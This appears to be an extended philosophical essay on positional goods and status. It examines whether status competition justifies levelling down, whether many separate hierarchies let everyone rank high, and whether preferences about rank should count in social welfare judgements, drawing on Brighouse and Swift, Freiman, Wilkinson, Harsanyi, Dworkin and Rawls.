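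There is some evidence that money can compensate for lost rank. Illoong and Meyersson-Milgrom, whose work Grolleau and colleagues describe, studied how changes in workers' relative wages affected their decisions to leave in more than 400 mergers and acquisitions. They concluded that workers cared about their status, but that higher pay or working alongside high performers in other occupations at the firm could make up for losing it. However, the study covered employees whose relative pay had changed in a merger, and some of the chief executives who refused to take second place may have wanted the top job more than any sum the other side could offer.

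## Do positional goods give a reason for equality?

In the status-score model, adding up utilities favoured a three-way tie only when a low rank hurt more than a high rank pleased. Brighouse and Swift argued in 2006 that positional goods give a different reason for equality that should persuade even people who see no value in equality itself.

Their argument bears on the old levelling-down objection. Suppose one person has a wellbeing of 25 and another has 9. If a government reduces the first person to 9 and gives the second nothing, the two are equal but nobody is better off. Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, explains why this is awkward for egalitarians who think equality is good in itself. They can say that the change is bad overall, but they must accept that it makes things better in at least one respect, while their critics see nothing good in it.

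Prioritarians avoid the objection because they do not value equality. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, in absolute terms. One way to express this is to add up the square roots of people's wellbeing. Raising the worse-off person from 9 to 16 then adds 1 to the total, because √9 is 3 and √16 is 4. Raising the better-off person by the same amount, from 25 to 32, adds only about 0.66. Levelling down from (25, 9) to (9, 9) cuts the total from 8 to 6, and a prioritarian does not consider it an improvement in any respect.

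Prioritarians give extra weight to a benefit for someone worse off, even when it is no larger than the benefit someone else would receive. Parfit (1997) observes that the same increase in resources usually benefits a worse-off person more, but he compares benefits of equal size, so the extra weight is separate from this effect.

### The argument of Brighouse and Swift

Their argument has four premises:

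1. The worth of a positional good to its owner depends on her place in the distribution of that good.
2. If the people above her have less of it, her place improves, and her own share becomes worth more to her.
3. This is an absolute benefit, because she can now get more with what she has.
4. Benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is.

We therefore have a reason to reduce what better-off people have of a positional good, even if we cannot give it to anyone else. *Priority and Position* (Freiman 2014) quotes Brighouse and Swift's example of a rule that stops some people from taking doctorates. The rule does not add to what people with master's degrees know, but it makes their degrees count for more with employers.

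Suppose the rule changes two people's wellbeing from 25 and 9 to 18 and 16. The total stays at 34, so a utilitarian is indifferent. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of wellbeing approves, because that sum rises from 8 to about 8.24. Freiman and Tyssedal both point out that this is not levelling down in the sense of the original objection, because somebody gains. The rule levels down education but raises the wellbeing of the person with less education.

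Brighouse and Swift stress that the argument does not rely on envy, and they do not claim that levelling down is always right. The abstract of an early draft, which Brighouse posted as Harry (2004) in *More on Positional Goods*, allows that an unequal distribution may leave some people worse off in one good but better off all things considered. The draft also gives a separate reason for levelling down, which is that it can make a competition fairer. In *Putting Educational Equality in Its Place*, Brighouse and Swift (2008) add that educational equality is only one value among several and can give way to family life and economic growth.

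Cass calls the wider claim the convergence thesis. It holds that egalitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians (who want everyone to have enough) all have reason to favour an equal, or not too unequal, distribution of positional goods, even though they disagree about how to distribute most other goods.

### Ten applicants for three jobs

Tyssedal thinks the second premise is false in the case Brighouse and Swift use most. He imagines ten people applying for three good jobs, which go to the three with the most education. For example, the ten might have 20, 19, 18, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 years of schooling.

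Narrowing the gaps without changing the order still helps nobody. But if a government caps schooling at 16 years, four people tie for three jobs. If employers then draw lots, the fourth applicant's chance rises from zero to three in four, and each of the first three falls from certainty to the same chance. The other six still have no chance. The applicant with 10 years of schooling gains nothing until the cap comes down to 10, which gives everyone a three in ten chance. This should trouble a prioritarian, because the person she most wants to help is the last to benefit.

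At that point, Tyssedal says, education has become useless for getting a job, so levelling down has destroyed its value as a means instead of distributing that value more equally. There are still only three jobs, and employers need some other way to fill them. We can't know in advance whether the new method will favour the people who lost under the old one. He considers the possibility of doing better under an unknown method too slight to count as a benefit.

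He is right that education being positional is not enough to show that levelling down helps the worse off. But Brighouse and Swift need levelling down only to move jobs towards people who are worse off, not to create jobs, and a three in ten chance of a good job is a benefit to someone who had none. Whether the worse off get that chance depends on what replaces schooling as the basis for hiring. A lottery would give it to the least-schooled applicant, while hiring through family connections might give all three jobs to the same people as before.

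Even a lottery is a limited success by prioritarian standards, because it still leaves three people with good jobs and seven without. If the ten are otherwise equally well off, a prioritarian who looks only at how people end up has no reason to prefer one set of winners to another. But she has reason to prefer that the applicants with little schooling win if they are also poorer or less healthy, as they often are.

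### If better schooling creates jobs

Freiman disputes the assumption that the number of good jobs is fixed. In his example, Donna, who has a doctorate, gets a job at a research institute over Mary, who has a master's degree. Donna then cures cancer, wins new funding and a promotion, and hires Mary for a better job than the one she missed out on. Mary's educational rank hasn't changed, but her degree has got her a better job than it would have if Donna had been kept out of graduate school.

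Freiman admits that the story is fanciful, but his argument needs it only to be possible. He argues that a good is positional "in principle" only if increasing its supply cannot make it more valuable to people who have less of it, if their rank stays the same. Education as a means to a job fails this test, because educated people can create jobs. Donna's degree does harm Mary's chances at any one moment, just as a rich shopper can outbid a poor one for apples while the supply is fixed. But apples are not positional, because farmers can grow more.

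Education might still be positional "in practice" if growth came too slowly to help the people now losing out, but Freiman doubts that growth is that slow. He cites an estimate that each extra year of schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to a country's annual growth. If levelling down cut schooling by an average of one year per person and growth fell from 3 to 2.42 per cent, he calculates that a worker who started on $20,000 would lose nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career. Levelling down would fail by its own standard if it prevented six jobs for less-educated people for every five it opened to them.

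The $400,000 figure applies to a very drastic policy. To lower average schooling by a year by cutting only the schooling of the best-educated fifth of the population, a government would have to take five years from each of them. A ban on a few expensive advantages would presumably reduce growth far less. Freiman calls his comments on the evidence suggestive, and Cass adds that the benefits of an educated elite do not necessarily reach the poorest.

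The apple comparison also works better for some jobs than for others. Economic growth can create more jobs that are safe, interesting and well paid, but it can't give a political party a second leader without changing what the post is. When people compete for such posts, Donna's extra education does harm Mary's prospects, and later growth can't give Mary the post.

In *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, Freiman extends the objection to school spending. He argues that rich parents' spending on education benefits poorer children, and that a cap would lead those parents to favour their own children in less useful ways. Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, also holds that the case for levelling down fails on its own terms, and prefers to start from the benefits of education that do not depend on what others have.

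### Equalising credentials

Employers use credentials to tell applicants apart. If everyone received the same SAT score, Freiman notes, the score would be useless. He expects that people whose degrees no longer distinguished them would try to stand out in other ways, such as through chess, theatre or athletics. Competition over degrees would give way to competition in these pursuits, which might do less than education to create jobs.

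This is a strong objection to making everyone's qualifications identical, but a weaker one to the rule against doctorates. If nobody could study beyond a master's degree, employers could still compare marks, references and work experience. Applicants would compete for those instead, but they might spend fewer years doing it. The poor would gain if parents' money mattered less in the new contest than in the old one, and lose if it mattered more.

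Governments can also weaken the link between education and jobs without reducing anyone's education. Cass mentions requiring employers to ignore qualifications beyond those a job needs. Prioritarians would probably prefer such a rule to levelling down if it worked, because the better-educated would keep their knowledge and everyone else would still benefit from it.

### Lawsuits, elections and wealth

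Hiring by rank is a hard case for Brighouse and Swift because narrowing the gap between candidates changes nothing until one catches up with or overtakes another. In other contests, every reduction in the gap helps the weaker side. Suppose two people go to court, and each one's chance of winning equals her share of their total spending on lawyers. One spends $40,000 and the other $10,000, so the poorer litigant has a 20 per cent chance. A spending limit of $30,000 each raises her chance to 25 per cent, and a limit of $10,000 raises it to 50 per cent, although she still spends only $10,000. The lower limit also cuts their combined spending from $50,000 to $20,000.

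Here levelling down does what the second premise requires. Growth cannot replace it, because a lawsuit cannot have two winners however rich the country is. Levelling down also loses little else, since much of what each side's lawyers do cancels the other side's work, though a limit set too low might leave a court with badly argued cases. Campaign money is similar. Tyssedal grants that levelling it down is plausible, but he thinks we can explain why without a theory of positional goods, because voters should choose between parties on their programmes and candidates, not their funds. His argument is close to Brighouse and Swift's own appeal to fair competition, so two arguments support a limit on campaign spending.

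Whether levelling down is justified still depends on how much the worse-off person gains. Drissen objects that Brighouse and Swift's conclusion looks automatic only if the contest is zero-sum, and few contests are. In the earlier pair at (25, 9), the square roots add up to 8. If levelling down lowers the better-off person from 25 to 18, the square-root rule justifies it when the worse-off person gains 6, since √18 + √15 is about 8.12, but not when they gain 5, since √18 + √14 is about 7.98. A different prioritarian might set the line elsewhere. Only a believer in leximin, the view that the worst-off person's interests come first however small they are, would accept the policy for any gain.

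Wealth is a less certain case. Adam Smith's labourer needed a linen shirt to appear respectable, and Cass argues that the modern equivalents are a smartphone, a credit card and an address. In a vastly richer society, people might need cashmere and crocodile leather. The size of the gap in wealth matters here, so narrowing it could help even without full equality.

Freiman replies that people mostly compare themselves with those near them, so taking money from the very rich may do little for the self-respect of the poor. He adds that a richer society has more clubs and communities to join. Cass answers that a poor person who belongs to a club can still be excluded in wider society, where others may not want them as a colleague, friend or neighbour. But he agrees that levelling down wealth is not the only remedy. Having less money would be less of a threat if money bought only consumer goods,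 and not political influence or much better healthcare and schools. Attitudes can also change, as in Maoist China, where great wealth was itself a stigma.

### Equal citizenship

Cass thinks the convergence thesis holds best for a good that Brighouse and Swift did not consider, which he calls civic status. This is a person's rank as a citizen under a society's legal, political and social institutions. Equal civic status requires goods such as equal basic liberties and adequate education and healthcare. It also requires that the state provide these goods because it regards people as equals, and that everyone know it does. If a government gave one group the same rights as everyone else out of pity for the group's supposed inferiority, its members would not have equal status.

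Civic status is position-defined, like first place in a race. A government can't make up for low civic status by giving everyone more rights and income, because second-class citizens are still second-class when everyone's rights expand. It also can't break the link between relative position and the good's value, as it might with education and jobs. If some citizens rank high, others must rank low, so the lowest rank is never better than it would be under equality. Even Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities that benefit the worst off, therefore requires equal civic status.

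Tyssedal's objection does not apply here. After employers equalise credentials, they still have to turn seven applicants away, but a state can abolish a class of inferior citizens without putting anyone else in its place, because everyone can have equal citizenship at once. Abolition does leave people who want to rank above their fellow citizens worse off, and Cass admits that a prioritarian could in theory permit an inferior class if the other benefits were large enough. He thinks few would, because being officially inferior harms people so seriously. This claim about wellbeing is not true by definition, but it is very plausible.

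The argument does not apply to every rank. Cass points out that if every runner received a gold medal, the medal would no longer be what the runners had wanted. He also accepts that athletes and musicians can enjoy more esteem than others, and that bosses can have limited authority over employees, as long as all of them are equals as citizens.

For schooling, equal citizenship supports limits on inequality but not strict equality. Cass draws on the philosopher Debra Satz, who argues that whether people have an adequate education depends on what those at the top receive as well as those at the bottom. Citizens are not equals, she says, if a closed elite passes privileged access to political and economic power from one generation to the next. On her view, a government might have to curb elite schooling even if that schooling brought better jobs to the poor, but it might not have to if schooling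 gave nobody such privileged access. Satz notes that in Sweden people can reach high political office through the labour movement, and the more such routes there are, the less an elite education threatens anyone's standing as a citizen. Brighouse and Swift (2009) accept that adequacy has a place in educational justice, but not that it is the only principle.

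## Can everyone rank high if there are many hierarchies?

Only one person can be first in a ranking, but people can rank each other in as many fields as they like. If Ana cares most about being good at chess and Ben cares most about being good at running, both may be able to rank high without getting in each other's way. Some writers have therefore argued that having many hierarchies can reduce conflict over rank without making people equal.

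The philosopher Robert Nozick made this argument in his discussion of envy and self-esteem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else can sink only one. The man and his neighbours think he is very good, until the professional star Jerry West comes along. Nozick concluded that people can judge how well they do something only by comparing themselves with others. Nobody takes pride in being able to speak a language, for example, because nearly everyone can. If he is right, raising everyone's abilities would not raise their self-esteem, and equalising one thing, such as wealth, might only lead people to judge themselves by something else.

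Nozick thought a society could best avoid large differences in self-esteem if its members disagreed about how much each kind of achievement matters. Each person would then have a better chance of finding something he does well and some others also consider important.

In a 2006 article for the magazine *Policy*, Will Wilkinson, a writer at the libertarian Cato Institute, accepted that each hierarchy has a fixed number of high places but argued that people can keep creating new hierarchies because "there is no limit to the possible forms of excellence". Nobody could be a chart-topping pop star before radio, or a champion triathlete before bicycles, and every new club, church or musical genre gives people another way to stand out. He concluded that governments don't need to do anything about the harm that status competition is supposed to cause.

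### Chess and running

Suppose Ana beats Ben at chess but loses to him at running. Each win scores 1 and each loss scores −1, as in the status-score model with two people. Ana and Ben each divide a total weight of 1 between the two fields. If Ana puts 0.8 on chess and 0.2 on running, her utility from rank is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Ben also gets 0.6 if he puts 0.8 on running and 0.2 on chess. The table shows their utilities under other weights, with the same contest results.

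| Ana's weight on chess | Ben's weight on chess | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

If Ana's weight on chess is *p* and Ben's is *q*, her utility is 2*p* − 1, his is 1 − 2*q*, and the total is 2(*p* − *q*). The total is above zero only if Ana cares more about chess than Ben does. Both utilities are above zero only if she puts more than half her weight on chess and he puts more than half his on running. So a second hierarchy is not enough unless people also weight the fields differently, in favour of what they are good at.

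In the last row, Ana cares most about running and Ben cares most about chess. Each envies the other's talent, and both are worse off than if rank did not matter to them.

In larger groups, too, the scores in each field total zero, so a field adds to total utility only if the people who rank high in it tend to give it more weight than the people who rank low. Some people may also rank low in every field. If Cal loses to both Ana and Ben at chess and at running, his score is negative however he weights the two. For a positive score, he needs a third field that he is good at and cares about.

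### Do people care most about what they are good at?

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979, gives one reason to think they often do. According to the theory, people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to. A group that compares badly with another may therefore look for a new basis of comparison, or value the old one less. Tajfel and Turner cited an experiment by Gérard Lemaine in which groups of children competed to build huts. A group with poorer building materials made a garden around its hut, then tried to persuade its rivals and the adult judges that the garden should count.

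These children gave more weight to something they could do well, their garden, as people must in the chess and running example. But they also wanted people outside their group to accept the new standard, and the group with the better hut had no reason to agree.

Some people seem able to feel they rank high without outsiders agreeing. Sanchez (2006), in *A Hierarchy of Hierarchies*, recalls that the cliques at his high school never shared a single ranking. The athletes, hippies, skaters, computer enthusiasts and drama students each thought their own group was at the top. One man's memories of his school are weak evidence, and a reader of his post wondered whether the skaters were as confident as the athletes.

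People's weights and abilities may also come to match simply because people practise what they care about and give up what they are bad at. This would fit the finding by Mageli, Mannberg and Heen that people care more about rank in areas central to their identity, although their survey did not show that people did well in those areas.

High rank in a small field also has to affect how people feel. Cameron Anderson and colleagues examined this in four studies, reported in *The Local-Ladder Effect* (2012). The respect and admiration that people had in face-to-face groups, such as their friends or coworkers, predicted their wellbeing better than their socioeconomic status did. One study followed business students through graduation and found that their wellbeing rose or fell with their standing in their groups.

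This supports Wilkinson's view that people do not need to be rich or famous to feel well regarded. It is weaker support for the claim that everyone can rank high, because the benefit may come from being respected rather than from outranking anyone. If the benefit comes from rank, someone in each group still ranks lowest.

### Do people rank the fields as well?

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2006) objected in *Class, Flatus, Parties* that Wilkinson's many hierarchies are not separate. He imagines an office worker whose colleagues despise him but who plays a powerful elf in an online game at home. The game does not make up for the contempt, Farrell argues, because people also rank the hierarchies themselves and know roughly where their own stands. Outside their own fields, a world-class Scrabble player gets little respect compared with a world-class footballer. PopMatters' *Against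 the case against zero-sum positionality* makes the same objection from personal experience. Its writer says almost nobody he meets would grant him status for a thorough knowledge of Bob Dylan's albums, however much he might want it.

Wilkinson replied that Farrell had confused status with fame. He was writing about status as people experience it, which depends on how those around them treat them. The quarterback of a champion school team in a football-crazy Texas town felt that he was at the top. Peyton Manning, then a professional star, was better, richer and more famous, but the boy never met him. Wilkinson also denied that people agree on how different fields rank against each other. He asked whether Manning or John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, had higher status, and thought the question made no sense.

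That example proves less than Wilkinson thought, because people may be unable to say whether a great judge ranks above a great quarterback and still agree that both rank above a Scrabble champion. Farrell conceded in the comments on his post that people disagree about which fields count for more. He maintained only that many hierarchies can make everyone happy if they are unconnected, and that in fact they clearly are connected.

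Suppose Ana is first in chess and Ben is first in running, so each scores 1 in their own field, but everyone ranks chess above running. In general standing, Ana then scores 1 and Ben scores −1. Let *g* be the share of weight that both put on general standing, with the rest on standing in their own field. Ana's utility is (1 − *g*) + *g* = 1, and Ben's is (1 − *g*) − *g* = 1 − 2*g*. If *g* is 0.2, Ben still gets 0.6, but if *g* is 0.7, he gets −0.4. A shared ranking of fields therefore brings back some of the conflict that separate hierarchies removed, but brings it all back only if people care about nothing except general standing.

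Farrell added that hobby groups are valuable mainly because they bring together people with a shared interest. The PopMatters article describes a similar case, a weekly session in which the writer and his friends play music that nobody else may ever hear. He values it partly because he stops thinking about where he ranks. This pleasure is non-positional, so everyone in the room can have it. A contented hobby group is therefore not necessarily evidence for Wilkinson, since its members may be contented for reasons unrelated to rank.

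### What earns status in 14 countries

*Human Status Criteria* (Buss, Durkee and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of whether people agree about status. The researchers asked 2,751 people in 14 countries to rate how 240 acts, traits and events would affect a person's status and reputation among their peers, on a scale from −4 to 4. Being a trusted group member had the highest average rating, at 3.05, followed by being intelligent and getting into a prestigious university. Being known as a thief had the lowest, at −3.30. To check this wording, the researchers later asked separate groups of Americans about status alone or reputation alone. These ratings correlated with the original ones from every country, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.95.

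Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, asked 515 other Americans what each of the rated characteristics revealed about a person's ability and willingness to benefit or harm others. Those judgements explained 90 per cent of the variation in the characteristics' average effects on status, and benefits mattered much more than harms. Scrabble champions may get so little respect outside Scrabble because people who do not play or follow the game gain nothing from the champions' skill.

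So much agreement about what to admire limits how far people can escape a low rank by changing groups. If nearly every group respects intelligence, reliability and a well-paid job, someone who has all three will tend to rank high in several hierarchies. Someone who is lazy and unreliable will struggle to find a group that admires him for it. He will tend to rank low in several hierarchies, and new ones will help him only if they reward something else.

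But people who agree on what earns status can still disagree about who has it. Buss and colleagues asked about a person's standing among peers, so two people can each be the most trusted member of their own group. They did not ask anyone to rank chess against running, or one group against another. Individual ratings also varied. Ratings of an executive position averaged 2.62 with a standard deviation of 1.53, so some people thought it mattered much less than others did. Most of the samples had average ages in the low twenties. The researchers note that their list is incomplete, and that some modern subcultures prize skills such as computer coding.

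On balance, the study is evidence against the idea that people can make any trait a source of esteem, but it does not show that everyone belongs to a single hierarchy.

### How many hierarchies can there be?

Many hierarchies can stop status from being zero-sum only if they meet two criteria. Rank within a hierarchy must matter to its members as much as wider rank would have mattered if they had never joined, and there must be no limit on how many independent hierarchies people can create. Wilkinson's quarterback seems to meet the first criterion, but Farrell's office worker does not, because he would still prefer his colleagues' respect. Farrell thought the man would be happier if skill at online games impressed people in bars, which Farrell believed it did to some extent in South Korea.

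The second criterion is hard to meet because a hierarchy needs members, who have limited time. A commenter on Farrell's post who played the board game Go estimated that it has about 10,000 active players in the United States. He wrote that a local club may still draw only five people, whose skills differ so much that they can hardly play each other. Ranking first among five people is easier than ranking first among 10,000, but it probably means less.

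Smaller groups can still reduce the harm done by low rank. Suppose a club of 100 members splits into ten clubs of ten, whose members compare themselves only with each other. In the status-score model, the leader of each club now scores 9 instead of 99, and the last member scores −9 instead of −99. The scores still total zero, but if everyone has a weight of 1 and negative scores count double, total utility rises from −2,500 to −250. If members care about the proportion of people above them rather than the number, however, being last of ten is as bad as being last of a hundred, and the split makes little difference.

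The split also creates ten last places where there was one. Somebody who was fiftieth in the large club could be last in her new one. Sanchez noticed this danger too. He expected billionaires to compare themselves with other billionaires, perhaps envying those with several billion, and he called this a "many-ways-to-be-mediocre" account of status.

New hierarchies may also not stay independent of existing ones. Another commenter on Farrell's post pointed out that people can buy high-level characters in online games, so wealth can decide who ranks high there as well. A third answered that the buyers play badly and other players soon find them out. Both could be right, since a rich player may buy the appearance of high rank without getting the respect that goes with it.

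The economist Vlad Tarko is more hopeful that there will be many hierarchies. In *Polycentric status contests* (2026), he uses a theoretical model to predict that markets tend to break up the worst kinds of positional goods into competing hierarchies, while governments often prop up hierarchies that have a monopoly. But a person who ranks low in the old hierarchy benefits from a new one only if she ranks higher there and comes to care about it.

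People can choose a club more freely than they can choose what to care about. A review called *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans* notes that people rely on each other's judgements of status, and that a way of ranking each other easily becomes entrenched once they start using it. Wilkinson admits that changing one's frame of reference can be extremely difficult. If it were easy, his argument would lead to an implausible conclusion. As a commenter on Farrell's post observed, people who could choose to care only about what they can control would be content under any political system, including a totalitarian one.

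More hierarchies also don't help people who want a high rank as a means to a scarce good. In another comment, the philosopher Chris Bertram complained that Wilkinson had confused such goods with status. A champion runner who wants a house in a beautiful place will still lose it to a richer buyer.

### Ranks that cannot be compared

If nothing settles whether chess counts for more than running, the best chess player may not rank above, below or level with the best runner. Mathematicians call an ordering partial if it allows incomparable pairs like this. Several people in a partial ordering can have nobody above them, whereas a complete ranking without ties has only one such person. Ana and Ben can therefore both get what they want if each wants only to have nobody above them. If each wants to rank above everyone else, at most one of them can succeed, and neither does if their ranks are incomparable.

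When one person stops being compared with others, those others can still end up worse off. Suppose A ranks above B and B ranks above C, with scores of 2, 0 and −2. C then leaves for a field of her own, where nobody compares her with the other two. Her score rises to 0, but A's falls to 1 and B's falls to −1, because each has lost someone they ranked above. B, now at the bottom, may end up better off if he also finds a field that suits him, but he has no reason to welcome C's departure for its own sake.

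A society may also have reasons to keep some comparisons. One commenter noted that large cars were losing prestige in parts of Britain. Drivers who cared only about their own circle's opinion would never feel ashamed of driving one, so a society of fully separate hierarchies would lose a way of discouraging harmful behaviour.

### People who want to be first overall

Having many hierarchies reduces conflict most among people who want to be good at a particular activity and respected by others who care about it. A chess player who wants this doesn't compete with runners, though she may still compete with other chess players, because each field has its own contest for first place. Separate hierarchies help less as people give more weight to general standing, and they don't help people who care only about general standing.

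In the example of Ana and Ben, such people have a *g* of 1. Ana then gets 1 and Ben gets −1, for a total of zero, and his victories at running are worth nothing to him. Inventing a new sport would not raise the total. It might let Ben overtake Ana, if people admire it enough, but she would lose what he gained.

If people disagree about which fields matter most, Ana and Ben may each believe they are first overall, like the cliques at Sanchez's school. That could satisfy someone who only wants to feel superior, and both would be successful under Wilkinson's account of status as people experience it. But if Ana wants everybody else to acknowledge her as first, she would still have to win over Ben's admirers and Ben himself.

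## Should preferences about rank count in a social judgement?

Creating new hierarchies does not help people who want to be first overall, and adding up everyone's preferences gives the highest places to whoever wants them most. Another response is to leave the wish for rank out of the sum. Several philosophers and economists have argued for excluding some preferences, though mostly with sadism or racism in mind rather than ambition.

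A caste system shows why someone might want to exclude preferences about rank from a social judgement. Suppose 1,000 citizens share the same rank, above a caste of ten people. In the status-score model, each citizen scores 10 and each member of the caste scores −1,000, so the totals of 10,000 and −10,000 cancel. If the citizens give rank a weight of 1.1 and the caste members give it a weight of 1, the sum is +1,000, and a planner who counts every preference has a reason to keep the caste.

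### Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities, but he did not want to include all of them. In his essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he corrects people's preferences in two ways before adding them. He first replaces the preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. He then removes clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He accepts that these may survive the first correction, since a calm and well-informed person can still be malicious.

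He removes them because a utilitarian's moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt someone else out of ill will. A malicious man remains a member of the moral community, so his hunger and illnesses still count, but the hostile part of his personality is left out when defining what is good for society.

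Other utilitarians would count even sadism. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) describes J. J. C. Smart's view that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that people recoil from sadism only because sadists invariably do harm. R. M. Hare thought that in any realistic case the victims' suffering would outweigh the persecutors' satisfaction. Harsanyi answered in 1988 that if the persecutors outnumber their victims by enough, the sum will favour persecution. The caste example has the same structure, and it needs only a slight difference in how much people care.

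### Dworkin and Goodin

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for leaving out many more preferences. He thought utilitarians should count only personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and not external preferences, which concern the allocation of these to others. In his example, a white applicant to a segregated law school might favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one.

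Dworkin called counting people's preferences about what others get a form of double counting. Suppose Ana and Ben want the last place on a course equally strongly. Cal doesn't want a place, but he likes Ana and hopes she gets it. If a planner counts Cal's hope, Ben loses the place because Cal likes Ana better. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring a hope like Cal's would be undercounting, because it would deny Cal the weight that other people's wishes receive. Dworkin later explained that he had meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

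He had a better argument, about a Nazi who wants Jewish people's preferences to count for less. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences count equally, so they cannot be neutral about a preference that denies this. Chang doubts that counting the Nazi's preference would be a strict contradiction. But a utilitarian who counted it would have to make some people worse off to act on a political belief he considers false, just because enough people hold it.

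This argument applies to the citizens who want a caste beneath them if they think its members are worth less than they are, which seems likely. It does not apply to an ordinary wish for rank, since Ana can want to beat Ben at chess without thinking his preferences matter less than hers. Double counting isn't a problem either, since the planner adds one wish from Ana and one from Ben.

Whether Ana's wish is external depends on what counts as a good, and, as Chang points out, Dworkin never says. If standing above Ben is a good that Ana enjoys, her preference is personal. If only things like houses and meals are goods, a wish to own a larger house than Ben is partly a preference about how much Ben has, and so partly external. Dworkin's rule would also exclude some kind wishes, such as those of Mageli's respondents who wanted an imaginary grandchild to earn more than others.

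Robert Goodin's 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences" defends excluding some preferences from social judgements. Goodin compares this with rights, which he calls output filters because they block certain results whatever people want, as when a constitution forbids hereditary titles. An input filter removes the wish for a title before anyone adds up preferences. The difference matters because people who want to be above others may seek rank through schools or housing if they can't have titles.

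Goodin hoped to find reasons for laundering within people's own preferences, by asking why they want what they want. A smoker who keeps trying to give up would prefer not to have the craving, and a planner who discourages smoking respects that preference. The same reasoning applies to someone who wishes she cared less about rank, but not to someone who is content to be ambitious. Goodin also argued that making decisions together forces people to launder their own preferences to some extent. McAdams's neighbours, who each want a house in order to get ahead of the others but would not admit it, would have to give some other reason at a public meeting.

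### Does the winner want the loser to mind?

Harsanyi did not include the wish for rank in his list of antisocial preferences, and he seems not to have thought it belonged there. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) lists social status and success, along with money, love and respect, among the things people ordinarily want from the outside world.

To check whether the wish belongs on the list, we can ask whether the person would still have what she wanted if the losers did not mind losing. Suppose Ana wins her chess club's championship, and Ben, who comes second, goes home happy. Ana has what she wanted if she wanted to be champion, but not if she wanted Ben to suffer.

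The sadistic Ana wants Ben to feel distress, while for the proud Ana any distress he feels is a side effect of getting what she wants. Harsanyi's reason for excluding a preference therefore applies only to the sadistic Ana. People who wish the proud Ana well have some reason to help her become champion, just as they would have some reason to help her get a job that Ben also wants. But goodwill towards Ben gives them a reason to spare him distress. Her wish and his distress should therefore both count, and if he would lose more than she would gain, the social judgement should go against her.

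Some proud people seem to need the people they beat to mind losing. A champion may take little pride in a title nobody else wanted, so she wants rivals who care about winning, and those rivals will usually be disappointed when they lose. This still differs from sadism, because she could wish them a quick recovery without giving up anything she wanted.

Envy is harder to classify because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think it includes a desire that the rival not have the good. A man who envies Ben's car and wants somebody to steal it would be satisfied even if Ben didn't mind the theft. The test therefore does not class him with the sadist, although Harsanyi would exclude his wish. We can identify him only by asking whether he would be content to own an equally good car while Ben kept his.

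But a similar question also counts against the proud Ana. If the club offered to name Ben joint champion, she would refuse, because his being below her is part of what she wants. An applicant for the last place on a course, by contrast, would be happy for the college to add another place for Ben. The wish for rank therefore falls between ordinary competition and malice. It is closer to ordinary competition when low rank does the loser little harm, as in a chess club, and closer to malice when everyone knows that low rank ruins people's lives and some still insist on having others beneath them.

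A standard objection to excluding any preferences is that it is hard to decide which ones to exclude, and Harsanyi admitted in a footnote that he did not have a clear rule. He mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a formal criterion. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major step forward for utilitarians.

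*Consistency between taste*, a paper on social choice, discusses laundering, or excluding some preferences from a social judgement, in connection with a test that supposes everyone shares a given taste. If everyone wanted to be first, almost no one would get their wish. That alone doesn't justify excluding the wish, because the same would happen if everyone wanted to lead the same political party for the sake of its policies, and few people would call that wish antisocial. The best reply to the objection is that planners can exclude clear cases of cruelty without knowing where the line falls, and can count doubtful cases along with the harm they do.

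### Excluding envy but not pride

Harsanyi's list includes envy but not pride. A planner who followed it literally might dismiss the distress of people at the bottom as envy while still counting the pleasure of people at the top.

Suppose A, B and C rank in that order and all give rank a weight of 1, so their utilities from rank are 2, 0 and −2.

| What the planner counts | Total for the order A, B, C | Total for a three-way tie |
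|---|---|---|
| Pleasure at the top and distress at the bottom | 0 | 0 |
| Only pleasure at the top | 2 | 0 |
| Only distress at the bottom | −2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A planner who leaves out only envy will prefer a hierarchy to equality, and one who leaves out only pride will prefer equality. Since people gain as much from pride as they lose from envy, either preference comes from the planner's choice of what to leave out. The planner should count both feelings or neither, unless he has a separate reason to treat them differently.

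Whether a social judge counts people's preferences about rank matters only when some people care about rank more than others. Counting these preferences favours those who care most. If the judge ignores them, he is indifferent between all the rankings, and nobody has a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

### Self-respect and excusable envy

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave a reason for treating the people at the bottom differently. He considered self-respect perhaps the most important of the primary goods, which are things that any rational person wants whatever else he wants. A person with self-respect believes that his plan of life is worth carrying out and that he can carry it out. Low status can destroy these beliefs, so a planner who ignores all preferences about rank may seem to ignore one of the worst things that can happen to a person.

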